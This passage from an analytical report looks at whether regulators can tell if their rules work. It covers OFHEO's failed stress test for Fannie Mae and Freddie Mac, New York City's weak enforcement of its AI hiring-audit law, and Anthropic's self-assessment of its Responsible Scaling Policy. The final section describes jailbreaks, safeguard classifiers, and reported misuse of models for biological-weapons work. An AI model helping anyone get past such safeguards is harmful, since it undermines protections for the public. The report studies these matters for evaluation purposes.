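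Their evidence that people neglect uncertainty is weaker. Participants seemed to discount imprecise studies less than Bayes' rule requires, but only one of three tests was significant. In another part of the experiment, participants divided a small fund between cash transfers, school meals and further research, knowing that the researchers would carry out one person's choice. Those who saw wide margins of error allocated 8.4 percentage points less of it to cash transfers, so they paid some attention to precision.

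Vivalt and Coville simulated how these biases would affect a typical participant who read six studies. That person would estimate the programme's effect at 4.5 percentage points, compared with 4.1 for an unbiased reader, and would consider a range of plausible values nearly a third narrower. An error of this size would lead an official to overrate a rule that works, but would hardly be enough to convince her that an ineffective rule works.

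Policymakers began with higher expectations than researchers and were more certain of them, though they knew less about the programmes. As a group, their expectations resembled the spread of results in 36 real studies of cash transfers, so they were not absurd, and policymakers may only have been too sure of their individual guesses. Vivalt and Coville found no significant difference in bias between policymakers, aid staff and researchers, but their study included only about 80 policymakers and could have missed a moderate difference.

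These policymakers are more like regulators than elected politicians are. But they had little at stake, since they were using invented results to judge programmes they had not designed. An official reading figures about her own rule has more reason to be optimistic.

Officials may also be misled by the kind of evidence they prefer. Nakajima (2021) asked staff at US state and local education agencies to choose between studies. They preferred large studies and studies from places like their own, but had no preference for experiments over observational research. A regulator with the same preferences could easily credit a rule with an improvement that would have happened anyway.

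People make cruder mistakes on politically divisive questions. Casper Dahlmann and Niels Bjørn Grund Petersen describe in Good Authority, a political science site, how they and their colleagues surveyed 954 local politicians in Denmark, where councils run schools. The politicians compared parents' satisfaction with two schools, one of which had clearly better ratings. When the researchers labelled them "School A" and "School B", most politicians read the figures correctly. Other politicians, who saw the same figures labelled "Public School" and "Private School", often misread them in favour of the kind of provision they already preferred.

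A second experiment compared public and private providers of rehabilitation after surgery. Politicians received one, three or five pieces of information, all favoring the same provider. The more information they had, the more their existing attitudes shaped their answers, although the researchers had expected the larger amounts to overcome those attitudes. A representative sample of 1,000 Danish citizens gave roughly the same results.

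Regulators do not run for election on a party's programme, and whether an audit rule works is usually a less partisan question than who should run schools. Dahlmann and Petersen stress that politicians read the data well when they had no strong attitude about the subject. But ordinary citizens made the same errors as politicians, so holding elected office is not the cause. An official who has spent five years building a rule may be as attached to it as a politician is to public schools. The findings seem most relevant to legislators who sponsored an AI law and agency heads who campaigned for it, and least relevant to an analyst who joined last year.

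More evidence sometimes corrects officials' mistaken beliefs. *Informing civil servants to make better decisions* (Research to Action, 2019) reports on a study by Daniel Rogger and Ravi Somani in which incentives to gather evidence before making decisions significantly reduced errors in the beliefs of civil servants in Ethiopia. Some false beliefs in government evidently persist because nobody has checked them against the evidence. Officials who learn bad news may still not act on it, a possibility other researchers have tested in a field experiment.

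### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

A US financial regulator's experience between 2002 and 2008 shows how a mistaken assessment can last for years. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are companies that Congress chartered to support the housing market. They buy mortgages from lenders and guarantee investors against default, and by mid-2008 they held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of home loans. In 1992 Congress created the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO) to keep them solvent and told it to set a capital requirement using a stress test. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs a company's losses, and a stress test estimates how much of it a severe downturn would use up.

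Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, reconstructed the test and its errors. It worked as follows:

1. OFHEO used loans made between 1979 and 1997 to estimate how likely borrowers were to default or repay early, given the loan's age, its size relative to the house's value and other characteristics.
2. It adjusted the model to reflect the worst regional losses it had identified, on loans made in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Oklahoma in 1983 and 1984.
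3. Each quarter it ran the companies' current mortgages through the model, assuming that house prices would follow the path they had taken in that region from 1984 to 1993.
4. It projected ten years of income and losses under both rising and falling interest rates. Each company needed enough capital to stay solvent throughout, plus 30 per cent for management and operational risks.

OFHEO took almost a decade to finish the rule. In July 2002 its director, Armando Falcon, told a congressional subcommittee that it was "a very strong, robust rule" and that the companies were "safe and sound and well capitalized" (House Committee on Financial Services, *OFHEO Risk-Based Capital Stress Test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac*, 2002). He also asked for permanent funding for his agency. The subcommittee's chairman, Richard Baker, pointed out that Fannie Mae had failed a draft of the test on data from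 1996 and 1997. When another member asked about criticism, Falcon replied that some people found the rule too lenient and others too tough.

Outside experts were just as confident. Frame and colleagues recall that three prominent economists, Joseph Stiglitz, Jonathan Orszag and Peter Orszag, put the companies' risk of insolvency at "effectively zero" if they met the standard. The economists' paper appeared in a series called Fannie Mae Papers.

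Both companies reported more capital than the test required in all 24 quarters up to June 2008, usually by a wide margin. On 6 September 2008 the government judged them insolvent and took control. The US Treasury eventually gave them $187.5 billion.

The main fault was that OFHEO never re-estimated its model, although the mortgage market had changed. In data from before 2000, a borrower whose loan covered more than 90 per cent of the house's value was about four times as likely to default as one whose loan covered less than 60 per cent. In data from 2001 to 2008, the first borrower was 16 times as likely to default. At the end of 2007, the original model implied that about 0.5 per cent of the companies' standard 30-year loans would default over two years, but about 2 per cent did. The model made this error even when Frame and colleagues gave it the true path of house prices and interest rates.

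They then repeated the stress test with better models. One used OFHEO's own equations but re-estimated them every quarter with recent data. Another added credit scores, the borrower's paperwork, local unemployment and county house prices. They compared the projected losses with a separate legal minimum for capital, which was 0.45 per cent of the loans that the companies guaranteed:

| Model | When projected losses first exceeded 0.45% | Projected losses at the time of the takeover |
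|---|---|---|
| OFHEO's original | Third quarter of 2008 | 0.51% |
| Re-estimated every quarter | Fourth quarter of 2007 | 1.7% |
| Re-estimated, with added variables | Second quarter of 2007 | 3.7% |

The figures cover only 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, about three-quarters of the companies' business. On those loans, routine maintenance of the model would have produced a warning nine months earlier, and a fuller revision more than a year earlier.

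OFHEO's house-price scenario was also too mild. Prices in it fell 11 per cent from peak to trough, while actual prices fell almost 18 per cent. Frame and colleagues do not consider this a flaw in itself, because a test that guarded against every conceivable crash could cost more than it was worth, and few people in the market expected such a fall. They do criticise the scenario's timing, because its prices rose by 2 per cent over the first ten quarters, when new mortgages are at growing risk of default. With the fullest model and the real price path, projected losses would have passed the minimum in the third quarter of 2006, two years before the takeover. A harsher scenario could therefore have revealed the problem, but this does not show that OFHEO should have known about it, because nobody had that price path in 2006.

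Even the improved test would have reassured officials for too long. It covered only loans that the companies already held or guaranteed, but more than half of their mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007. It implied that the companies could have survived the same crash two years earlier with no capital at all, which Frame and colleagues do not find plausible. Leaving out future loans was deliberate. Congress's auditors advised against including them in 2002 because any assumption about them would be speculative.

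These errors could last without anyone hiding anything. OFHEO published every equation and parameter in the government's official journal, and Falcon released the computer code. Anyone with suitable loan data could have checked the forecasts, as Frame and colleagues later did with data from a commercial supplier. But there was little reason to check until late 2006. The model's forecasts were only slightly too low, and each quarterly pass was consistent with the low defaults that everyone could see while house prices rose.

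Publishing the test may have helped preserve its errors. The law required OFHEO to describe the test precisely enough for anyone to apply it, and every material change required a new proposal, public comments and review by other agencies. The companies could calculate their requirement in advance and plan around it. Frame and colleagues conclude that full disclosure turned the test into a compliance exercise and gave the companies less reason to invest in their own risk management.

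Fannie Mae misstated its accounts in these years. After OFHEO forced it to correct them, the revised figures showed that its capital had been below the legal minimum in 2002 and 2003 and had barely met the stress-test requirement in 2003. But accurate accounts would not have removed the forecasting error, which Frame and colleagues reproduced from the published parameters and independent loan data.

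### Did the regulator already know?

One objection to such accounts is that officials often know what is wrong with their regime but lack the money or legal power to fix it. The record of James Lockhart, who became head of OFHEO in May 2006, supports much of this objection. In *Testimony of James B. Lockhart*, Lockhart (2010) told the commission investigating the financial crisis that he had been very frustrated by how "ineffective and outdated" the model was. He said the minimum capital standards allowed the companies to operate with about $1 of capital for every $100 of exposure. A month before the government took over the companies, he had described them as legally "adequately capitalized" while arguing that the law was inadequate.

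Lockhart had an obvious reason to say this in 2010, but he had said similar things before the companies failed. HousingWire's *Current GSE Capital Levels May Not Match Risk, Says OFHEO's Lockhart* quotes him complaining that OFHEO had to use a model that "omits key Enterprise risks". In its April 2008 report to Congress, OFHEO (2008) called both companies "a significant supervisory concern" because of growing mortgage and credit risk.

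OFHEO also faced real constraints. The U.S. Treasury told Congress in early 2008 that the law prescribed the stress test in great detail. In HousingWire's *OFHEO GSE Reform Need Critical*, Lockhart says the agency had known its budget at the start of the year in only two of its fifteen years. According to Frame and colleagues, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac spent $172.4 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007. After OFHEO investigated Fannie Mae's accounting, its initial budget for 2005 required that Falcon be replaced before the agency could spend the money.

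The stress test is therefore a poor example of sincere misjudgement after May 2006, because the man in charge did not trust it. Falcon's years are a better example. We cannot tell from a transcript what he privately thought, and he was asking for money when he praised the rule. But his agency challenged Fannie Mae over its accounts, so it does not look captured. He also released the code that would let others prove him wrong, and someone who knew the test was bad would have had reason not to do that.

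Lack of power also explains less than Lockhart's testimony suggests. The 1992 law fixed the interest-rate scenarios and the method for choosing the benchmark losses, but not the parameters of the default model. OFHEO could change parts of the rule, and did so through technical amendments in December 2006. Re-estimating the model would have been slow and politically risky, but the agency could still have run an updated version internally, without altering the requirement, to see whether the companies were in trouble. Falcon had told Congress in 2002 that he wanted to use the test as an analytical tool in this way.

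According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *September 2008*, officials also later admitted that they had paid too much attention to operational problems and too little to credit risk, the danger that borrowers would not repay. That focus is understandable after an accounting scandal, and it probably felt like rigorous supervision. The commission concluded that OFHEO had lacked the authority and capacity to regulate the companies adequately.

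Political pressure is another part of the explanation. In March 2008 OFHEO cut the extra capital it demanded from 30 to 20 per cent above the legal minimum. *Statement of James B. Lockhart* announced the cut as part of a major initiative to support the mortgage market. Days earlier, in an email that the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission quotes, Lockhart had told a Treasury official and both chief executives that letting the companies take on more risk without new capital struck him as "perverse". In this case he recognised the danger but gave way to the pressure.

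Congress supplied the missing powers on 30 July 2008, when a new law replaced OFHEO with a stronger agency, still under Lockhart. In August that agency told both companies that they were adequately capitalised, relying on figures that the companies' own managers had certified. Meanwhile, bank supervisors from the Federal Reserve and another federal agency had gained access to the companies' books and found that they had set aside far too little for future losses. Henry Paulson, the Treasury secretary, told the commission that he needed three weeks to convince Lockhart and his agency that there was a capital shortfall. This is Paulson's account, and Lockhart had long considered the legal standard for "adequately capitalised" too weak. New capital rules would also have taken more than a month to write. But if Paulson is right, Lockhart still needed outsiders to persuade him that the companies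 were failing, even though he had distrusted the model for two years and now had the authority he had asked for.

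## Did New York City know whether its AI hiring law was obeyed?

The New York City agency that enforces the city's AI hiring law did not know how many employers were obeying it. In the law's first two years, the agency relied mainly on complaints and received almost none. It found one problem when it checked 32 companies, but state auditors then checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Outside researchers could not find out how many employers were complying either, because the law in effect lets employers decide whether it covers them.

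### What the law requires

Local Law 144 of 2021 bars employers and employment agencies from using an "automated employment decision tool" on job applicants, or on staff seeking promotion, unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. *Null Compliance* (2024), the first field study of the law, calls it the first in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023.

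The definition, which Mondaq's *Navigating New York City's Law On Use Of AI In Hiring* sets out, covers software that uses machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI to produce a simple output, such as a score or a recommendation. It leaves out spreadsheets, databases and junk mail filters. The output must also "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under DCWP's rules, that happens only if the employer does one of the following:

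- relies on the output alone;
- gives the output more weight than any other single criterion;
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion drawn from other factors, including a person's judgement.

Two employers can therefore use the same software but have different duties, depending on how much their hiring managers say they rely on the score.

A covered employer has three duties. It must have the tool audited, and the auditor must calculate impact ratios (each group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate) by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by each combination of the two. The employer must publish a summary of the audit on its website. It must also tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least 10 business days before using it, though a general notice on its careers page is enough. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. *Null Compliance* points out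 that the law does not specify whether violations are counted by tool, by applicant or by job advertisement.

DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide to Local Law 144, confirms that the law does not require employers to take any particular action based on audit results, although other laws against discrimination still apply. The law also sets no minimum impact ratio, whereas US federal agencies have long used the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb under which a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination.

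The law aimed to reduce discrimination through publicity, which works only if applicants find the audits of hiring tools. As *Null Compliance* reconstructs the reasoning, applicants who know about a tool and can read its audit will avoid unfair employers, which gives employers and software vendors a reason to choose fairer models.

### Waiting for complaints

DCWP took complaints through its website and through 311, the city's general information line. The DCWP guide tells people to include details of the job, the name and type of the tool, any notice they received and an explanation of the suspected violation. Someone whose employer gave no notice is unlikely to know that a tool was used, let alone its name, so an employer that posts a notice but skips the audit is easier to report than one that does neither.

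A complaint count can reveal little about how widespread violations are, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose employers run 10,000 applicants through unaudited tools without telling them. If one applicant in 100 finds out, and one in ten of those calls 311, there are ten calls. If three-quarters of those calls never reach the department, it receives two or three complaints. With 1,000 such applicants, it would probably receive none. The department would have to distinguish a large problem from a small one by a difference of two or three complaints.

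The department received two complaints in two years, according to a vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. In June 2025 Vilda Vera Mayuga, then the head of DCWP, told a city council committee that the number had not been significant. Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, added that the department would "continue to maintain a culture of compliance" by educating people first. She did not say that the law had reduced discrimination, but in using that phrase she assumed that employers were complying. She may have honestly inferred this from how few complaints there were. She also acknowledged that the department had no expertise in AI or discrimination and that the previous mayor's administration had given it no new resources for the job.

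Sources disagree about whether DCWP could have done more. *Null Compliance* says that the law gave it no power to investigate on its own initiative. According to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the state's auditors concluded that the law allowed proactive enforcement and that the department rarely tried it. DCWP could at least read employers' websites without waiting for a complaint, and it once did so.

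### The Comptroller's audit

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The auditors called the enforcement system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). They interviewed officials at three city agencies, read DCWP's procedures, tested the complaint line and repeated the department's only known review of companies.

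For that review, DCWP looked at 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The auditors found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the people who did them, the data and methods, and how companies published the results. DLA Piper reports that DCWP did not use its own "Enforcement Workbook" or consult the city's Office of Technology and Innovation when it judged these cases. National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) reports that DCWP had arranged to get technical help from that office and had acknowledged that its own technical capability was limited.

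The 17 are potential violations, and one company may account for several, so they can't be turned into a rate. If all of them proved real, the department's review caught at most one in 17. Neither review provides much evidence about the city's employers in general. The 32 companies came from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), so the sample left out any employer that ignored the law altogether. The auditors did look for such employers by searching federal discrimination cases and consumer protection complaints for companies that sold or used hiring software.

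Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to 311 never reached DCWP (nine of 12, according to the vendor's blog post). With so few calls, the true share of lost complaints could plausibly be anywhere from about 43 to 95 per cent, but even 43 per cent would be a serious fault. According to Timko and Schmidt, one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. The city did not record most of the calls as complaints about hiring tools, so DCWP could not have found the fault by reading its own log.

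Better routing would not have solved the whole problem. Applicants often don't know that a tool has screened them, according to *Addressing Housing Discrimination Complaints* (2025), an Office of the New York State Comptroller newsletter that also announced the hiring audit.

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to clarify its instructions, train staff, track complaints from start to finish, consult the technology office and check whether companies renew their audits each year. But it declined to study why there were so few complaints, to set up a way of finding violations without them, or to fully investigate the potential violations the auditors had found, though it said it might look at some.

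The department's reply is weak on the main point. It had little evidence of non-compliance because it had hardly looked, and it rejected the recommendations most likely to show whether its belief was right. Lack of money did limit what it could do, but asking why a complaint line gets almost no complaints need not cost much.

The published accounts of the audit come from firms that gain when employers expect stricter enforcement. DLA Piper advises employers on compliance, and Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits under this law. However, their figures agree, and DCWP accepted most of the audit's recommendations.

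### What a missing audit means

Researchers had tried to measure compliance well before the state did. For the study *Null Compliance*, 155 students acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers about five months after enforcement began. They found audit reports for 18 employers (about 5 per cent) and notices to applicants for 13 (about 3 per cent). Consumer Reports, one of the organisations behind the study, concluded in *New Research* that job seekers can't be expected to find or use these disclosures.

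The low figures suggest that most employers broke the law, but the study does not draw that conclusion. It lists seven reasons why an employer might have no visible audit or notice:

- it uses no such tool;
- it uses one but has never heard of the law;
- it has decided that its tool falls outside the definition;
- it accepts that the law applies but is still looking for an auditor;
- it has done the audit and withheld the result to limit its legal risk;
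- it sends the notice by email or post, as the law permits;
- it has published everything somewhere hard to find.

Some of these are violations and some are not, and a website does not show which one applies. The study calls this situation "null compliance". The difficulty lies in the denominator of the compliance rate:

compliance rate = covered employers that obey ÷ all covered employers

The students' search is consistent with both high and low compliance. Assuming that only the 18 employers with audits obeyed the audit rule, the compliance rate was 90 per cent if the law covered 20 of the 391 employers, and 9 per cent if it covered 200.

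City officials have drawn opposite conclusions from the lack of published audits, and neither conclusion follows from the evidence. A data profile by the City of New York listed the share of employers without published audits under the words "In spite of Local Law 144", as if each of them had broken the law. DCWP, however, saw no sign of widespread violation.

Employers also have a financial reason not to publish audits. *Null Compliance* puts the maximum fine at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day, for a single continuing violation. A discrimination lawsuit can cost far more, and a published audit with a low impact ratio would help the person suing. An employer that is unsure whether the law covers it may decide that a fine is the smaller risk.

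An investigator with the power to demand documents could find out which employers use covered tools. The city could find out more cheaply by changing the law to require every employer that uses hiring software either to file an audit or to declare in writing why it is exempt. Officials could check these declarations, and it would be easier to punish an employer for a false one than for saying nothing.

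### What the published audits contain

In June 2025, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues presented a larger study, *Auditing the Audits*, at a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. They collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. After hundreds of hours of searching, they had 44 reports containing 116 audits. They found audits for about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies, although more than 98 per cent of those companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry report. Much of that software may fall outside the law, so the gap suggests possible violations but does not measure them.

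The audits were often poor evidence even where they followed the rules. Three-quarters of the reports used records of real applicants, while 16 per cent used "test data", for which DCWP had set no standards. In at least one case, the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random number function. Employers may legally pool their records with those of other companies that use the same tool, so readers often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. Several employers appeared to have posted the same underlying results, all from audits by DCI Consulting, though pooling could explain this.

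For tools that score applicants, the law's measure is the share of each group that scores above the median, but an employer may interview only the top tenth. A tool could score equal shares of men and women above the median and still put few women in the top tenth.

Missing information about applicants matters most. In 83 per cent of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants and left them out of the calculation. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how far these people could change the results. If a tool selected *s* of the *n* applicants known to belong to a group, and *x* more applicants are of unknown group, the group's true selection rate lies between two extremes:

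s ÷ (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) ÷ (n + x)

The ratio is lowest if all the unknown applicants belong to the group and the tool rejected them, and highest if they all belong to it and the tool selected them. For example, if a hypothetical tool selects 80 of 200 women and 40 per cent of men, the women's selection rate divided by the men's is 1. If the sex of another 100 applicants is unknown, the ratio could be as low as 0.67, with 80 of 300 women selected, or as high as 1.5, with 180 of 300 selected.

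On this calculation, 70 per cent of the published ratios could really have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the unknown applicants are unlikely to all come from one group. When they made the more realistic assumption that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the share was still 28 per cent.

Taken at face value, the results were mixed. In 53 per cent of the audits, at least one group had a ratio below 0.8, always in comparisons by race or by race and sex together. The earlier study had found that 96 per cent of individual ratios were above 0.8. Both findings can be true because each audit reports ratios for many groups, and one low ratio is enough to put an audit in the 53 per cent. Employers with bad results also have the most reason not to publish them, so tools without published audits may be worse.

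The study did find some apparent violations. The law requires a new audit every year for any tool still in use, but the researchers found 2024 successors for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023. In 86 per cent of the audits, they could not find the date the employer began using the tool, which the summary must include. They knew of no enforcement action by DCWP. Two of the six authors work for the ACLU, a civil rights organisation, but the team published its data and code, so others can check the counts.

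Some employers replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address, erasing the old figures. DCWP keeps no public register of audits. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws make employers file each audit with the regulator before they use a tool, and that the regulator publish all the audits in one place.

### Did discrimination fall?

Nobody knows. *Null Compliance* concluded that researchers could not tell whether the law was reducing discrimination, increasing it or making it harder to monitor.

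To estimate the law's effect, an evaluator would need full hiring records from before and after July 2023, both in New York and in a similar city without such a law. The records would have to include final hiring decisions, which the audits leave out. The evaluator would also need to know which employers used covered tools. If a tenth of the city's hires passed through those tools, and the law raised the ratio of women's to men's hiring rates by 0.05 in those cases, the citywide ratio would rise by only about 0.005, a change that ordinary shifts in the job market would easily hide.

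The published audits can't replace such data. Some of the 2024 reports appeared to cover the same period as the 2023 ones, and few reports identified the software version. A rise in the average ratio could result from fairer tools, a different mix of companies or a better choice of test data.

Discrimination complaints would not supply the missing information either. DCWP passes them to the city's Commission on Human Rights, which enforces a different law. The Office of the New York State Comptroller reported in the same newsletter that this commission had let some housing discrimination cases sit for years and tracked its cases inadequately. The audit did not cover job discrimination, but it gives little reason to expect good statistics on it.

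New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) now requires the city's technology department to study how algorithmic tools affect city government employees "and the administration of their municipal duties". The study must cover the tools' effect on hiring for city jobs and on daily work, along with any feedback from staff. It does not cover private employers, who posted the audits that researchers have been collecting.

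The council passed the law on 18 December 2025, and it took effect without the mayor's signature. The technology department must report within three months of finishing the study, but the law sets no deadline for finishing it. The law expires once the report arrives, so there will be no second measurement to compare with the first. Officials could still learn something about a tool's effect by comparing the city's own hiring records from before and after an agency adopted it, but they would not learn whether Local Law 144 had changed what private employers do.

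### What has changed since the audit

DCWP's new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, and the mayor has announced plans to add 71 posts to the department's staff of 450. In September 2026 Levine announced a research and analytics division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026). This addresses much of Mayuga's complaint about resources. The Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026) reports that on 1 October DCWP and two other city agencies declared that a company cannot escape responsibility for breaking the law by blaming an algorithm.

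Enforcement of Local Law 144 itself shows less sign of change. WilmerHale's survey of Levine's first ten months describes a $131.5 million settlement with the delivery company DoorDash and mentions the hiring law, but reports no case under it. In August 2026, DCWP's web page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, still offered a complaint form, the original rule and recordings of meetings from May 2023, but no register of audits. DCWP may have made the improvements it promised to its training and call routing without announcing them.

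The department already looks for violations of another law without waiting for complaints. In February 2026 it wrote to more than 56,000 employers about sick leave, according to National Law Review's *NYC Employers* (2026). It had used a federal survey to estimate that between 46 and 63 per cent of workers, depending on the group, normally take paid sick leave when they have it. It now compares that benchmark with an employer's payroll records, and brings a charge if use is unusually low and other evidence shows that staff had trouble taking leave. For hiring software, the department could similarly start from vendors' customer lists and ask customers that have published no audit why they haven't.

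State law has also changed what an audit means for an employer. Since December 2025, New York's human rights law has expressly allowed claims over practices that have a discriminatory effect, even without intent. National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* warns employers that using a tool is risky when their own data show such an effect. This risk gives employers a stronger reason to fix a biased tool, but also to decide that Local Law 144 does not cover it.

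Connecticut has passed a law on hiring tools that borrows from New York City's, without waiting to learn whether the city's law works. The state law takes effect in October 2027. According to National Law Review, it keeps the notices to applicants but does not require bias audits.

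## Can AI companies tell whether their own safety policies reduce risk?

Safety staff inside an AI company can see far more than New York City's officials could. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published a judgement of its own safety policy. The policy seems to have changed what its engineers did, but Anthropic has not shown how far it reduced the risk of a catastrophe. The company also later found that one of its main safeguards had been switched off for some users for 11 months.

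### The 2023 design

Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, that the policy was the first safety framework of its kind and that 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones.

Under the policy, Anthropic promised to apply stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain level of capability, called a capability threshold, and to pause development and deployment if it could not apply them in time. Anthropic grouped the safeguards into "AI Safety Levels" (ASLs). ASL-3 has mattered most so far. It deals mainly with models that could help people with modest resources and expertise make chemical or biological weapons, and it includes measures against misuse and against the theft of a model's weights. Anthropic left ASL-4 and higher levels largely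 undefined, hoping to define them once it knew more.

In February 2026, when it announced a rewritten policy, Anthropic (2026) listed what it had hoped the original would achieve:

- Staff would treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model and so develop them faster.
- Other companies would introduce similar policies, which might become industry standards or laws.
- When a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would help to persuade other companies and governments to act.
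- By the time a threshold called for safeguards beyond one company's means, governments would be coordinating to provide them.

All of these are steps towards lower risk, and none has a target figure or date. The company also already knew the results when it published this list. Holden Karnofsky, who helped devise such policies in 2023 and later joined Anthropic, has said his own aims were broadly the same at the start.

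### The self-assessment

Anthropic's first claimed success is that the policy led it to build better classifiers, programs that scan users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content, such as help with biological weapons. This was a change in the company's behaviour, but whether it reduced harm depends on how many dangerous requests the classifiers block and whether the people making them get the same help elsewhere.

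Anthropic also counts it as a success that it could activate the ASL-3 safeguards, in May 2025, at what it considers a reasonable cost. This too is evidence about behaviour, but the company both set the standard and decided whether it had met it. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records that on 14 May 2025 the company narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing model weights. Anthropic reasoned that the main danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a trick for getting past the safeguards was more likely to lead to that than theft. That may be right, but the security standard was less demanding when Anthropic activated ASL-3 than it had been a month earlier.

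The third success Anthropic cites is that others followed its example. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks within months, and California, New York and the EU later made frameworks compulsory. These frameworks and laws are outputs, but Anthropic adds that some companies have also changed their behaviour by building classifiers against biological weapons.

Anthropic admits that its thresholds did not produce agreement about risk. Staff could not tell whether models that came close to a threshold had crossed it. In biology, the models passed most of the tests the company could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. This is the most important admission for judging the policy, because it means the company could not measure the risk it was trying to reduce.

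Governments acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped, particularly the US federal government. The company also concluded that it might be unable to provide some of the safeguards it had expected to need at higher levels without help from others. It cites a report by the research institute RAND that describes the strongest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

None of the successes shows whether the policies reduced harm. The closest thing to outcome data is a 154-page report on misuse of its models that Anthropic published in September 2026. It includes real cases in which scientific researchers used the models for work on biological weapons, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons*. Andrew Weber, a biosecurity expert who reviewed the report before its release, called the findings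 "chilling examples" in The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Cases like these show that the danger is real. But a company can only count the attempts it detects, so a rise in the count could mean that more people are trying or that detection has improved.

### An insider's estimate of the counterfactual

Karnofsky led the work on the new version of the policy and published his own longer account the day it came out. He believes that without something very like the policy, Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because of pressure from the policy. Many departments then had to cooperate. Engineers had to build the classifiers into the company's products and keep them cheap to run, and others had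 to deal with customers whose harmless requests got blocked. In his experience, a public goal backed by a senior officer got busy people to help.

Reporting also had an effect. In May 2025, Anthropic published a report explaining why it believed it met the ASL-3 standard. Karnofsky says that when colleagues later proposed changes to the classifiers, someone would often point out that the company would have to explain them in its next update.

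He is much less sure that the work was worth the effort, because the company might have done more good by making its models moderately resistant to misuse on a wider range of subjects. He has similar doubts about security. The policy led staff to concentrate on protecting model weights, in particular by limiting how fast data could leave the company's network, and he worries that they neglected duller improvements that would have helped against many kinds of attack. If he is right, the policy had a large effect on behaviour but may have misdirected some of the effort.

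His account is valuable because he saw the decisions being made. It is still one employee's estimate of what would have happened otherwise, and he was defending a revision he had led. An outsider might try to check it by comparing Anthropic with a developer that had no such policy. But the largest rivals adopted one within months, and as these policies spread, fewer developers were left to compare Anthropic with.

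### The biology trial

Karnofsky also mentioned a large randomised trial, with results still to come, as an example of how hard it is to show that the risk is high. The best match is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026), which is dated a few days before his post. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which Anthropic belongs, helped fund the study.

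The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks in a laboratory in Massachusetts. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The tasks stood in for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants worked alone and had to find out for themselves which methods and materials to use. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

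The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Five of the 76 people without AI did so (6.6 per cent), as did four of the 77 with it (5.2 per cent). Among AI users, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of the others, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. AI users also got further through the intermediate steps. After seeing the data, the researchers combined all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.6.

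So few people completed the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed an important effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19 per cent in the internet group and 40 per cent in the AI group. At the actual rates, they had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial is fairly good evidence against a very large effect on novices, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

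Tests done on a computer can give quite different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI raised novices' accuracy on biology questions and coding tasks from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. Many of the quick tests a company can run are more like these tasks than like eight weeks of work at a laboratory bench.

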